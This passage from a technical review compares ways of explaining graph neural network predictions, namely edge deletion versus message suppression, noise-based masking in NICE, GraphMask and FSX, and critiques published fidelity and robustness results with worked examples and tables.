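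However, soft selection in the study by Amara and colleagues does not suppress messages. In their GINs, a transformed edge weight is added to the sender's vector, so an edge with a weight of zero still carries the vector. In their GATs, the edge weight is one term of the attention score, so a zero-weight edge still receives attention. When they retrained networks on graphs without the highest-ranked edges, accuracy fell by tenths under hard selection but only by hundredths under soft selection. They conclude that the networks could still learn from the edges that soft selection was supposed to hide.

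Hard selection also removes nodes, which Di Mauro and colleagues' structural deletion does not. Amara and colleagues used only GINs on the two synthetic datasets, so changed message weights can't have caused the disagreement there. The disagreement probably came from messages that soft selection failed to silence, from the missing nodes, or from both.

### Deletion fidelity and the crossed design

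Deletion fidelity measures how much the output falls as one removes the edges that an explanation ranks highest. Di Mauro and colleagues remove the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50%, record the drop from the original output each time, and take the area under the resulting curve:

$$F_{OP} = \int_0^{0.5}\Big[\Phi(G)-\Phi\big(T_P(G,\,U_q(r_O))\big)\Big]\,dq$$

Here $\Phi$ is the output, such as the logit of the originally predicted class, and $U_q(r_O)$ is the top fraction $q$ of the ranking $r_O$. $O$ is the intervention used to build the ranking, and $P$ is the one used to test it. Each can be structural deletion ($S$) or message suppression ($M$). Since the range is 0.5 wide, an area of 0.5 corresponds to an average drop of 1.

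An explainer alters the network while computing its scores, so it also requires a choice of intervention. Di Mauro and colleagues used integrated gradients with a gate on each edge that opens gradually from 0 to 1. In the structural version, the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention, so a half-open edge counts as half an edge. In the message version, the gate multiplies the finished message. The two sets of scores can have different totals because closing all the gates has different effects. In a GCN, a node's own vector then has a weight of 1 in the structural version, where no other edges remain, and $1/d$ in the message version.

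Testing both rankings under both interventions gives four areas and two comparisons:

$$C_S = F_{SS}-F_{MS} \qquad\qquad C_M = F_{MM}-F_{SM}$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead when the test deletes edges, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's lead when the test suppresses messages. If both are positive, each ranking outperforms the other under its own intervention, so the better ranking depends on the test. Their sum $D$, the interaction, measures how much the structural ranking's advantage grows when the test changes from suppression to deletion. $D$ can be positive even when one ranking is better under both tests. With $C_S=2$ and $C_M=-1$, for instance, $D=1$ and the structural ranking is better under both.

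A small example shows how a reversal arises. Node $x$ receives the messages 6 and 5, and node $y$ receives 4 and 0. Each node takes the mean of its messages, and the output is the sum of the two means, 7.5.

| Message | Drop in output when suppressed | Drop in output when its edge is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 6, to $x$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| 5, to $x$ | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 4, to $y$ | 2 | 2 |
| 0, to $y$ | 0 | −2 |

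Suppression ranks the message of 6 highest because it is the largest, while deletion ranks the message of 4 highest because it is furthest above the mean of the other messages at its node. Removing only the top edge of each ranking gives $C_S = 2-0.5 = 1.5$ and $C_M = 3-2 = 1$. The message of 5 supports the output under suppression but lowers it under deletion, and the message of 0 has no effect under suppression but a large one under deletion. Each score correctly measures the effect of either silencing a message or deleting its edge.

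In this case the reversal was guaranteed, because each ranking puts first the edge whose removal matters most under its own intervention. A reversal isn't guaranteed in the experiment, because integrated gradients doesn't test edges one at a time and the experiment removes many together. It is still expected, so its size and the exceptions are more informative than the reversal itself.

### Results for integrated gradients

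The experiment used nine datasets in which each whole graph has a label. Four were synthetic, four contained molecules, and one, Reddit-Binary, contained online discussions. For each combination of dataset and architecture (GIN, GCN or GATv2), Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers. They explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They excluded Tox21, a dataset of toxic molecules, from the main analysis because the networks had hardly learned the task. Eight combinations with GCNs and three with GATv2s remained.

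GINs served as a control, since Proposition 1 predicts no difference between the two tests. The largest gap in the target logit across all nine datasets was about 0.000009, which is consistent with rounding error. A programming error is therefore unlikely to have caused the differences elsewhere.

For the other networks, the table shows how far each ranking leads under its own intervention, measured on the logit. The last two columns repeat the comparison with GNNExplainer.

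| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients, $C_S$ | Integrated gradients, $C_M$ | GNNExplainer, $C_S$ | GNNExplainer, $C_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
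| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With integrated gradients, the interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in those ten it was positive for every seed. In nine, each ranking outperformed the other under its own intervention. For GCNs on BACE, a set of molecules tested against an enzyme, the structural ranking lowered the logit on average by about 0.97 more than the other ranking when the test deleted edges, and by about 0.71 less when the test suppressed messages.

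In both exceptions, the message ranking did better under both tests. In Synth-Dist, the network predicts whether two house-shaped groups of nodes are close together. The interaction is clearly positive, at 1.131, but the structural ranking was slightly worse even when the test deleted edges. In BA-2Motifs, where the network distinguishes a house from a five-node ring, the interaction averaged −0.263 (95% interval −0.561 to 0.064). It varied with the network's depth, from 0.43 with two layers to −0.18 with three, −0.92 with four and −0.38 with five. Di Mauro and colleagues don't identify the cause.

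The BA-2Motifs result also depends on what counts as an edge. An undirected edge carries a message in each direction, and the main analysis scores and removes the two messages separately, so it can remove one and leave the other. When Di Mauro and colleagues treated both directions as one unit, the interaction on BA-2Motifs became 0.332, and each ranking did better under its own intervention in all 11 combinations.

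The choice of output also changes some verdicts. Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis with the margin (the logit minus a combined score for the other classes) and with the probability.

| Output | Positive interaction | Each ranking better under its own intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Margin | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Probability | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Although the totals are similar, the results for individual datasets change. When measured on the probability, the interaction is positive for BA-2Motifs and no longer established for SPMotif, another synthetic dataset. For SPMotif, the interaction falls from 0.497 on the logit to 0.015 on the margin, so nearly all of it was a shift shared by the other classes' scores, which has little bearing on why the network preferred one class. In most of the other combinations, the interaction on the margin is about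 twice that on the logit, as expected if the logits of two classes move by equal amounts in opposite directions. The margin seems the better choice for explaining a classification, for the same reason that the class direction has to include the other classes' weights.

The evidence is narrower for attention than for degree normalisation, because all three combinations with GATv2s use molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues also chose the logit as the main output only after discarding an earlier run, though before looking at these results. This choice probably doesn't affect the main finding, because the results are so consistent across seeds.

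### Results for GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer's mask can act on finished messages, as it does in PyTorch Geometric, or on the edges before the network computes degrees and attention. Di Mauro and colleagues built both versions and tested each by silencing messages and by deleting edges. Each mask did better under the intervention that matched it in only four of 11 combinations, and on the BA-MultiShapes dataset each did worse under the matching intervention.

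One likely reason is that GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the prediction, while deletion fidelity measures how far the output falls without them, so their objectives differ even when the intervention is the same. Another is that GNNExplainer's rankings are unstable. Five runs on the same graph often produced weakly correlated rankings, and in a separate trial even 1,600 optimisation steps, compared with the 100 used here, didn't reliably produce a stable ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore call this part exploratory, and the four of 11 shouldn't count as evidence that the intervention matters less for mask-learning methods in general.

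A simpler comparison avoids part of this problem by taking each ranking from the message version unchanged and testing it under both message suppression and edge deletion. The two areas differed in seven of 11 combinations on the logit, eight on the margin and nine on the probability. Neither intervention was consistently more favourable. On BA-2Motifs, the same rankings scored higher under suppression when measured on the logit, but higher under deletion on the probability.

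They also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, removing the same number of directed edges for both. Removing GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class more often in seven of the nine combinations tested. This comparison used only structural deletion, so it doesn't show whether the same would be true under suppression.

### What the choice means for evidence on robustness

Di Mauro and colleagues compared explanations of unaltered graphs and didn't measure how explanations respond to a perturbation. But robustness tests also remove edges, and part of a failure measured in these tests can come from removing the edges.

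Many such tests delete or add an edge outside the explanation and require the explanation to stay the same. But for a GCN applied to the three papers, deleting the edge between $v$ and $w$ raises $u$'s contribution to biology's lead from 1.22 to 1.5. An explainer is correct to raise $u$'s score by the same amount, though a test that compares scores would record a change. Suppressing $w$'s message leaves $u$'s contribution at 1.22, so any change in $u$'s score would need another cause.

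The same issue may affect Liu and colleagues' experiment, which linked an extra node to the target in a trained GCN. If the network recomputed the degrees, the new link also reduced the weights of all the other messages to the target. For example, if the target's degree, counting its edge to itself, rose from 4 to 5, each neighbour's message would lose about 11% of its weight. That wouldn't change the order of the neighbours in the last layer, but it would change the probabilities that Liu and colleagues' search method tries to match, whatever the direction of the added message.

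If an explainer masks messages but the test deletes edges, a low fidelity score can reflect that mismatch instead of a poor explanation. More generally, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that for some networks and graphs, changing which alterations a faithfulness measure allows can change an explanation's score by as much as the scale permits. In their experiment with three networks that produce their own explanations, such a change moved a different network into first place, although the leading scores were only a few points apart. A high score can also be misleading, since Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, found that most faithfulness measures can fail to detect explanations that have nothing to do with how the network decides.

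Whether to delete an edge or suppress its message depends on the question. A chemist who asks what would happen without a certain bond needs deletion, even though the resulting molecule may be impossible. Suppression is the right choice for finding out what a network does with one neighbour's message, even though the network wasn't trained with suppressed messages. When the question doesn't settle the choice, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the intervention together with the output, the class and the unit removed. Repeating a robustness test on a GIN would also help, because if the explanations fail there too, changed message weights can't be the cause.

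## Shrinking a message compared with replacing it by noise

A soft mask multiplies a message by a number ρ between 0 and 1, and message suppression is the extreme case where ρ is 0. Explainers such as GNNExplainer try many values in between, so the network often receives messages at half or a tenth of their normal length. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *NICE* that this mixes up two effects. The prediction may change because the network has lost the information in a message, or because the numbers inside the network have become smaller than usual. They propose replacing part of each message with random noise of the same length, which removes the information but preserves the length.

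### How far masks shrink the messages

Luo and colleagues define the scale $S$ of a layer as the mean squared length of its messages. If edge $e$ accounts for a fraction $\eta_e$ of the total squared length, masking multiplies the scale by

$$\frac{S_{\text{masked}}}{S} = 1-\sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

Their Theorem 1 states this as an upper bound, but their proof gives an equality. They call the resulting shrinkage scale drift.

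One test used the true explanation as the mask, with 1 for every edge of the chemical pattern and 0 for the rest, to check that poor masks weren't the cause. The scale still fell in both GCNs and GINs, and the vector representing the whole graph still moved away from the original.

In the Benzene dataset, the average molecule has about 22 bonds, and a benzene ring has six. If all messages are equally long, a mask that keeps only one ring lowers the scale to about 27% of its original value. The first-layer messages on the ring keep their full length, but the mean falls because it counts the removed messages as zeros. For the first layer, the theorem therefore shows only that the mask removed most of the messages. From the second layer on, the remaining messages can shrink because they come from atoms that received less input in earlier layers.

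The theorem doesn't cover that later shrinkage, because its proof holds the node vectors entering a layer fixed and masks only that layer's messages. Corollary 2 adds the logarithms of these separate one-layer factors to show that the drift grows at least linearly with depth. For example, if an edge with a mask value of 0.5 accounts for 10% of the squared length in each of three layers, each factor is 0.925 and their product is 0.79. In an actual run, though, masking the first layer changes the vectors that enter the second and can lengthen them. The messages $(3,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ add up to $(1,0)$, but removing the second leaves the longer vector $(3,0)$. The accumulation is therefore an empirical finding. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, the gap appears in the first layer and persists or widens in later ones.

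Shrinking a message isn't always a distortion. In a GIN, a missing neighbour also makes the sum of messages smaller, and a mask of zeros and ones gives exactly the same result as deleting the masked edges. The objection to shrinking messages is stronger when a mask removes most of a molecule at once, or when it uses values such as 0.5, which may not correspond to any real graph.

### Mixing a message with noise

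In place of the product $\rho m$, Luo and colleagues use

$$\tilde m = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of the same length as $m$ that points in a random direction. At $\rho=1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho=0$ it is pure noise. The squared length of the mixture is

$$\|\tilde m\|^2 = \rho\,\|m\|^2 + (1-\rho)\,\|\varepsilon\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}\;m^\top\varepsilon$$

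The first two terms add up to $\|m\|^2$ because $m$ and $\varepsilon$ have the same length. The last term averages to zero because $\varepsilon$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. With a message of length 5 and $\rho=0.64$, a single mixture can have any length between 1 and 7, but the squared length averages 25.

The square roots are necessary for this. In *Restricting the Flow*, an earlier paper on images, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) mixed a network's internal values with noise in the proportions λ and 1−λ. If the noise is independent of the signal and has the same variance, an equal mixture has only half that variance. Schulz and colleagues warn that their mixture doesn't generally keep the original mean and variance.

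### What happens to the sum

Luo and colleagues prove that noise preserves the expected squared length of each message. But the receiving node uses the sum of its messages, whose length also depends on how they point relative to one another. They don't analyse the sum, but a short calculation shows what happens to it. If the noise is independent for each neighbour, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i \tilde m_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|m_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\rho_i\rho_j}\;m_i^\top m_j$$

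The original sum has the same two terms without the factor $\sqrt{\rho_i\rho_j}$. Noise therefore preserves the first term but weakens the second, which measures how much the messages reinforce or cancel one another. The table gives the length of the sum, which for noise is the square root of the expected squared length.

| Messages | Original | All silenced | All replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
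| Nine identical messages of length 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Nine messages of length 1 at right angles to one another | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two opposite messages of length 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

Scale is thus preserved only when the messages are unrelated, and real messages usually aren't. Schneckenreiter, Freinschlag and colleagues (2024), in *GNN-VPA*, derive the same square-root growth for independent messages but note that independence is too strong an assumption. *GemNet* (2021), which presents a network for molecules, explains that messages are correlated partly because they all pass through the same weights.

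In a molecule, many neighbours of a carbon atom are also carbons, and their first-layer messages can be identical. When messages consist of zero-or-one features or ReLU outputs, which are never negative, the products $m_i^\top m_j$ can't be negative, so noise can only shorten the expected sum or leave it unchanged. It shortens the sum less than silencing the same messages would, but some scale drift remains. The noise also contains negative numbers, unlike the original messages.

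When messages cancel, noise has the opposite effect. In the four-neighbour example after the rotation, suppressing messages 3 and 4 leaves the logit at 1.8. Replacing them with independent noise adds a random amount to the logit, with a standard deviation of 2, and flips the predicted class in about 21% of draws. An explainer that uses noise could treat neighbours 3 and 4 as necessary, although together they contribute nothing. The effect is weaker when messages have more entries, because a random vector then rarely points along the class direction. With 32 entries, the hidden size in Luo and colleagues' networks, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and flips would be rare.

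Luo and colleagues' measurements partly resolve the objection. Messages in later layers depend on the sums in earlier ones, and the lengths of these later messages stayed much closer to the original under noise than under masks. So in these networks, the sums can't have shrunk as much under noise as they did under masking.

### Whether noise disturbs the prediction less

Keeping the scale stable is useful only if it makes the network's predictions more reliable. Luo and colleagues applied masks and noise to the same edges and measured how far the log-probability of the original class fell, counting any rise as zero. They tested both the true explanation and random selections of the same size.

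| Task | True explanation, mask | True explanation, noise | Random edges, mask | Random edges, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Benzene | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The paper reports that, compared with masks, noise reduces the damage to the prediction by 78.8% and the shift in the graph's vector by 70.9%, but these are averages over only the two tasks involving ring counts or ring sizes, with the true explanation. Over all six tasks, the averages are 24% and 32%. On the other four tasks, noise made hardly any difference for true explanations and did more damage than masks for random edges. One possible reason is that the true explanations cover 61% and 46% of the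 edges in the two ring tasks, far more than in the others, so the noise replaced a smaller part of the graph.

Luo and colleagues reply that this is consistent with their theory, because a stable scale removes only one source of disturbance and the random directions can still affect the prediction. They add that noise isn't meant to approximate deleting an edge. That seems right, but it weakens the case for noise as a general replacement for masks. Noise clearly helped keep the prediction close to the original on only two of the six tasks.

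### Learning which messages to restore

The explainer NICE starts with noise on every edge and learns which messages to restore. A small network, trained on many graphs, predicts one value of ρ for each edge and uses it in every layer. Because the noise makes the prediction vary, NICE draws 16 sets of noise, computes the drop $d$ in the log-probability of the original class for each, and minimises

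$$\underbrace{\mathrm{mean}(d)+\beta\,\mathrm{std}(d)}_{R(\rho)} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e \rho_e$$

The first part, $R$, is small if the restored messages reliably bring back the prediction. The second part penalises restoring too many messages. Luo and colleagues use β = 0.1 and λ = 1, and call the solution $\rho^\star$ the restoration boundary.

The values in $\rho^\star$ show how far each message was restored, which needn't match how much it helped. NICE therefore adapts integrated gradients. It moves all the values together from 0 to $\rho^\star$ and adds up how much each edge reduces $R$ on the way:

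$$s_e = -\rho_e^\star \int_0^1 \frac{\partial R}{\partial \rho_e}\bigg|_{\rho=t\rho^\star}\,dt$$

Like GNNExplainer, NICE probably fails to detect opposing neighbours, because $d$ counts only drops in the probability. A neighbour whose message only lowers the class's probability would get ρ = 0 and therefore a score of 0, the same as an irrelevant neighbour.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Luo and colleagues tested NICE on GINs that classify molecules, using the six tasks in the table and two more from B-XAIC, the dataset by Proszewska and colleagues. In Indole, the network must detect a particular pair of fused rings, and in PAINS, any of a varied set of substructures that cause false positives in drug screening. The networks classified 92% to 100% of test molecules correctly. The comparison included random scores, saliency, guided backpropagation, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and four newer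 explainers. For each method, they kept the 30% of edges with the highest scores and compared them with the true pattern.

NICE had an average recall (the share of true edges found) of 76.7%, compared with 68.1% for ConfExplainer, the best rival overall. Its average AUROC was 84.0%, compared with 76.4%. These are the reported gains of 8.67% and 7.57%, which are percentage points. Measured against the best rival on each dataset instead, the gains average 3.3 points for recall and 5.4 for AUROC. NICE had the highest AUROC on all eight datasets and the highest recall on seven. On Benzene, D4Explainer, which generates explanations meant to resemble the training data, found 96.8% of the true edges and NICE 82.6%. (The recall of 44% on Rings-Count is better than it looks, because 30% of the edges can't cover much more than half of a pattern that makes up 61% of them.)

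Luo and colleagues also measured fidelity, which here means how well the highest-ranked edges alone preserve the prediction. NICE did particularly well when they kept only 10% to 30% of the edges, and its lead narrowed as they kept more.

The ablations tested two parts of the objective on Benzene.

| Version | Mean drop in log-probability | Standard deviation of the drop | Average ρ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
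| Full objective | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Without the penalty on variation | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Without the penalty on restoring messages | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Both penalties help, but no ablation replaces the noise with ordinary masks while keeping the rest of NICE, so the results don't show whether the noise is responsible for the gains. The evidence for the integrated gradient is a comparison on a single graph, where it separates the true edges more clearly than $\rho^\star$ does.

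### GraphMask and the learned replacement

An older method, GraphMask, avoids zeros without using noise. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, were concerned that a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of the messages disappear. A message may then be needed only to keep up the number of inputs. GraphMask therefore replaces it with a learned vector $b$:

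$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

Here $z$ is 0 or 1, and all edges in a layer share the same $b$. Identical replacements add up in the same direction, so their sum can resemble the sum of aligned messages, unlike a sum of independent noise.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested GraphMask on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges. A network predicted whether one colour was more common than another, so every edge of those two colours mattered. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.4 for GraphMask, 90.8 for integrated gradients and 28.7 for GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer tended to keep a single edge of the more common colour, which is enough to reproduce the answer but isn't how the network reached it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. An adaptation of Schulz and colleagues' method, which replaced messages with Gaussian noise, scored 52.6.

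A version of GraphMask that also used a learned vector, but optimised the masks for each graph separately, scored only 41.2, so the vector wasn't the main reason for GraphMask's success. The full method trains one small network on many graphs to decide which messages to keep, using only information available when the message is sent. NICE also trains across graphs, which is another reason not to credit its gains to noise alone.

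The second experiment gives more direct evidence that shrinking messages can distort an explanation. A three-layer GNN answered questions by combining facts from several documents, with 59.0% accuracy. Removing all edges from the first layer lowered accuracy to 33.1%, while removing all edges from the last layer lowered it only to 52.0%. Yet integrated gradients gave the first layer 11.3% of the total attribution and the last layer 55.7%. GraphMask gave the first layer 51.6% and the last layer 19.6%.

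Schlichtkrull and colleagues blame the partly open masks that integrated gradients uses. In a linear network with all masks at 0.5, a path across three edges carries only an eighth of its signal, so distant information counts for too little. Using noise instead would reduce this problem but not remove it. At ρ = 0.5, each layer keeps about 71% of the clean signal, so about 35% would survive three layers, with noise making up the rest of the length. GNNExplainer's attribution was even more lopsided, at 4.3% and 83.8%, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute that to hindsight bias.

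Work on other kinds of network also favours a constant replacement over a random one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component's output with the constant that leaves the model's loss lowest. The paper attributes any extra loss under random replacement to misleading information in the replacement. By the same reasoning, part of the drop in probability under Luo and colleagues' noise may come from the noise rather than the missing message. The noise also preserves some information, because it keeps the message's length. In a network where a message is nonzero only if a pattern is present, the noise would still reveal the pattern.

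The standard software version of GraphMask differs from the published method. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer*, the code standardises every message and sets its negative entries to zero before applying the mask, so the messages $(3,1)$ and $(4,2)$ both become about $(1,0)$. The network therefore no longer computes its original function, even with all masks fully open. The code also trains from scratch for each explanation, which may bring back hindsight bias.

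### Shrinking one message at a time

Scale drift mainly affects explainers that mask many edges at once. *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks one message at a time, on one edge in one layer, without masking the others. It multiplies the message by a factor γ below 1, runs the rest of the network, and records the absolute change in the logit. It then uses the most sensitive 20% of these edge-and-layer combinations to define a subgraph, and scores the nodes in that subgraph with a variant of the Shapley value.

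Feng and colleagues' abstract describes the first step as a single forward pass, but the printed algorithm runs the network once for every edge and layer. For a molecule with 22 bonds, each carrying messages both ways, a three-layer network would need 132 runs, plus one for the original output. They still report that FSX ran faster than the methods they compared it with, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. On three-layer GINs for two molecular and two text datasets, removing the nodes that FSX ranked highest also lowered the predicted probability more than removing those the other methods ranked highest.

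FSX records only the absolute change, so it would rank the cancelling neighbours 3 and 4 first in the rotated example, as the size-ranked gradients did. If the subgraph can hold only two neighbours, the Shapley step can't correct this because it leaves out neighbours 1 and 2.

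## Random noise in node features and edges

NICE adds noise directly to the messages, and the explainer controls how much each message receives. Noise in the data, such as a wrong feature or a spurious edge, alters messages that the network then passes on, so an error at one node can change the explanation of another.

### How noise reaches the explained node

Suppose the three-paper graph gains a fourth paper, $x$, linked only to $u$, and a two-layer GCN classifies $v$. Noise in $x$'s features changes $x$'s message to $u$ in the first layer and $u$'s message to $v$ in the second. If we ignore the learned weights and ReLU, these messages are scaled by 0.41 and 0.33, so $v$'s final vector moves by about 14% of the change at $x$. Noise in $v$'s own features moves it by 39% of the change, because $v$ keeps part of the change in both layers and also receives some back from $u$ and $w$. With a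 third layer, noise from papers three links away could also affect $v$.

Edge noise in a GCN also changes the degrees, and so the weights of messages on other edges, just as deleting an edge does.

A gradient score for an edge usually shifts in proportion to small changes in the messages, but it can change abruptly when a ReLU neuron switches off. If noise moves the neuron's input from 0.05 to −0.05, its output hardly changes, but its contribution to the gradient disappears. GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for the noisy graph, and this mask can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the noise.

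### A bound on how far a gradient can move

*Probing GNN Explainers*, by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, compares the explanation $E_u$ of a node with the explanation $E_{u'}$ of a noisy copy. The copy has slightly different features or a few rewired edges, and the noise must not affect the prediction. The instability is the distance $\mathcal{D}(E_u, E_{u'})$, and an explanation is stable if it is below a small threshold.

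For plain gradients, they prove that the instability is at most a constant times the change in the node's features. The proof uses a network with one message-passing layer and one ordinary layer:

$$h = \mathrm{softplus}(s), \qquad s = W_a x_u + W_n \sum_v x_v, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{fc}\,h + b)$$

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and its slope is the sigmoid function σ, which lies between 0 and 1. The explanation is the gradient of the training loss with respect to $x_u$. Apart from its sign, this is

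$$g = W_a^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma(s)\big)\,W_{fc}^\top\,(y-\hat y)$$

where $y$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Agarwal and colleagues hold $\hat y$ fixed, so noise can change only the sigmoid term. That term changes no faster than its input $s$, and $s$ changes by $W_a(x_{u'}-x_u)$. Multiplying the sizes of all the factors gives

$$\|g'-g\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|y-\hat y\|\,\|W_{fc}\|\,\|W_a\|^2}_{\gamma_3}\;\|x_{u'}-x_u\|$$

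The constant is small when the network has small weights and predicts the label confidently. For deeper networks, the paper multiplies $\gamma_3$ by the size of each further layer's weights. The resulting constant is probably too small, because noise also changes the slopes in the later layers, which brings in those weights a second time.

The bound is useful only for small changes. Since the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, the gradient can never change by more than $\|y-\hat y\|\,\|W_{fc}\|\,\|W_a\|$, however strong the noise. The theorem's bound exceeds this limit when $\|W_a\|\,\|x_{u'}-x_u\|$ is greater than 1. In the experiments, each feature had a 10% chance of receiving Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. With Cora's 1,433 features, $\|x_{u'}-x_u\|$ is about 12, so if $\|W_a\|=1$, the bound is about 12 times the largest possible change.

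The theorem is also limited to noise in the node's own features. Noise in the neighbours would add a term containing $\|W_n\|$ times the change in the sum of their feature vectors, and rewiring even one edge can make that term large. For example, replacing neighbour $u$, with features $(3,0)$, by a paper with features $(0,1)$ moves the sum by about 3.2.

The result also assumes that the predicted probabilities stay the same whenever the predicted class does, which isn't always true. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the factor $y-\hat y$ becomes four times as large, and the gradient can grow with it. Another assumption is that some constant limits how fast the activation function's slope can change. The tested networks used ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so no such constant exists for them. Agarwal and colleagues found no violations of the bound on German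 credit, a graph of bank customers, but a loose bound would also produce no violations.

### Bounds for GraphMask and GraphLIME

GraphMask decides whether to keep an edge by passing the vectors of its two nodes through a small network. Agarwal and colleagues show that the resulting score changes by at most a constant times the change in those vectors. The constant depends on the small network's weights and its normalisation step. But the bound applies to changes in the vectors at the layer in question, after the GNN has already amplified or damped the noise. The proof also treats the mean and standard deviation used for normalisation as fixed, whereas standard layer normalisation recomputes them for every vector. GraphMask must either keep or drop each edge, so a tiny change in the score can still reverse the decision.

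GraphLIME is a surrogate method that looks for features whose similarities between nodes match the similarities between predictions. Its bound seems to be wrong as printed. In the proof's two-node case, if noise multiplies the similarity of the nodes by $a$, the bound is proportional to $2/(1+a)-1$. This is negative whenever the noise makes the nodes more alike, but the bound is on a distance, which can't be negative.

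### Measured instability and the level expected by chance

*Probing GNN Explainers* reports experiments on nine datasets, mostly with GraphSAGE networks. For each explanation, the researchers kept the top 25% of features or edges and measured the average difference between the selections before and after adding noise. They ran a separate fairness test on two of the datasets, Recidivism (defendants released on bail) and Credit defaulter (credit card customers). In this test, they flipped one sensitive feature, race or age, and measured the same difference.

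| Explainer | Recidivism, noise | Recidivism, one feature flipped | Credit defaulter, noise | Credit defaulter, one feature flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| Plain gradient | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.333 | 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.226 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.069 |
| GraphLIME | 0.264 | 0.072 | 0.225 | 0.063 |
| GraphMask | 0.251 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
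| GNNExplainer | 0.374 | 0.364 | 0.375 | 0.366 |
| PGExplainer | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.364 | 0.348 |

Two unrelated random selections of a quarter of the items differ on $2\times0.25\times0.75=0.375$ of the items on average, so GNNExplainer's score under noise is at chance level. Flipping one feature disturbed GraphLIME, GraphMask and the gradient methods much less than the noise did, but GNNExplainer's score hardly fell. This suggests that most of GNNExplainer's instability came from its own randomness rather than the noise. The same may be true of PGExplainer.

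Some scores on the citation networks can't be compared with these. Integrated gradients has an instability of 0.894 on Cora and 0.855 on PubMed, but the maximum should be 0.5, because two selections of a quarter of the items can differ on at most half of them. Ties may be responsible, since most papers lack most words and many features therefore score exactly zero. These scores contribute to Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that gradient methods are less stable than surrogate methods, but plain gradients scored only 0.154 on Cora and 0.139 on PubMed.

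### Noise that leaves the prediction alone

In *Are Graph Neural Network Explainers Robust to Graph Noises?*, Li, Verma and colleagues added random edges to graphs, then explained a GCN trained on the clean versions. They tested GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Gem, which trains a network to generate explanations. "Aggressive" noise could link any two nodes, while "conservative" noise linked only nodes outside the planted pattern or, in molecules, outside the chemical groups known to matter. For each type of noise, they selected 10%, 30%, 50% or 80% of the eligible nodes.

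Aggressive noise lowered the GCN's accuracy, while conservative noise hardly affected it. But under both kinds, removing the explanation changed the prediction less than it did without noise, and keeping only the explanation preserved the prediction less well. Li and colleagues conclude that the explainers aren't robust even when the network is.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. They compared fidelity scores, not the explanations themselves, and removing six edges naturally matters less in a graph with more edges. They also explained nodes outside the pattern, and the conservative noise did change those nodes' neighbourhoods. The amount of noise is unclear. The paper says each pair of selected nodes is joined with probability 0.1, but also that the number of new edges is 10% of the number of selected nodes. With 560 of the 700 nodes selected in BA-Shapes, a synthetic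 graph with 4,110 edges, the first description would add about 15,700 edges and the second would add 56.

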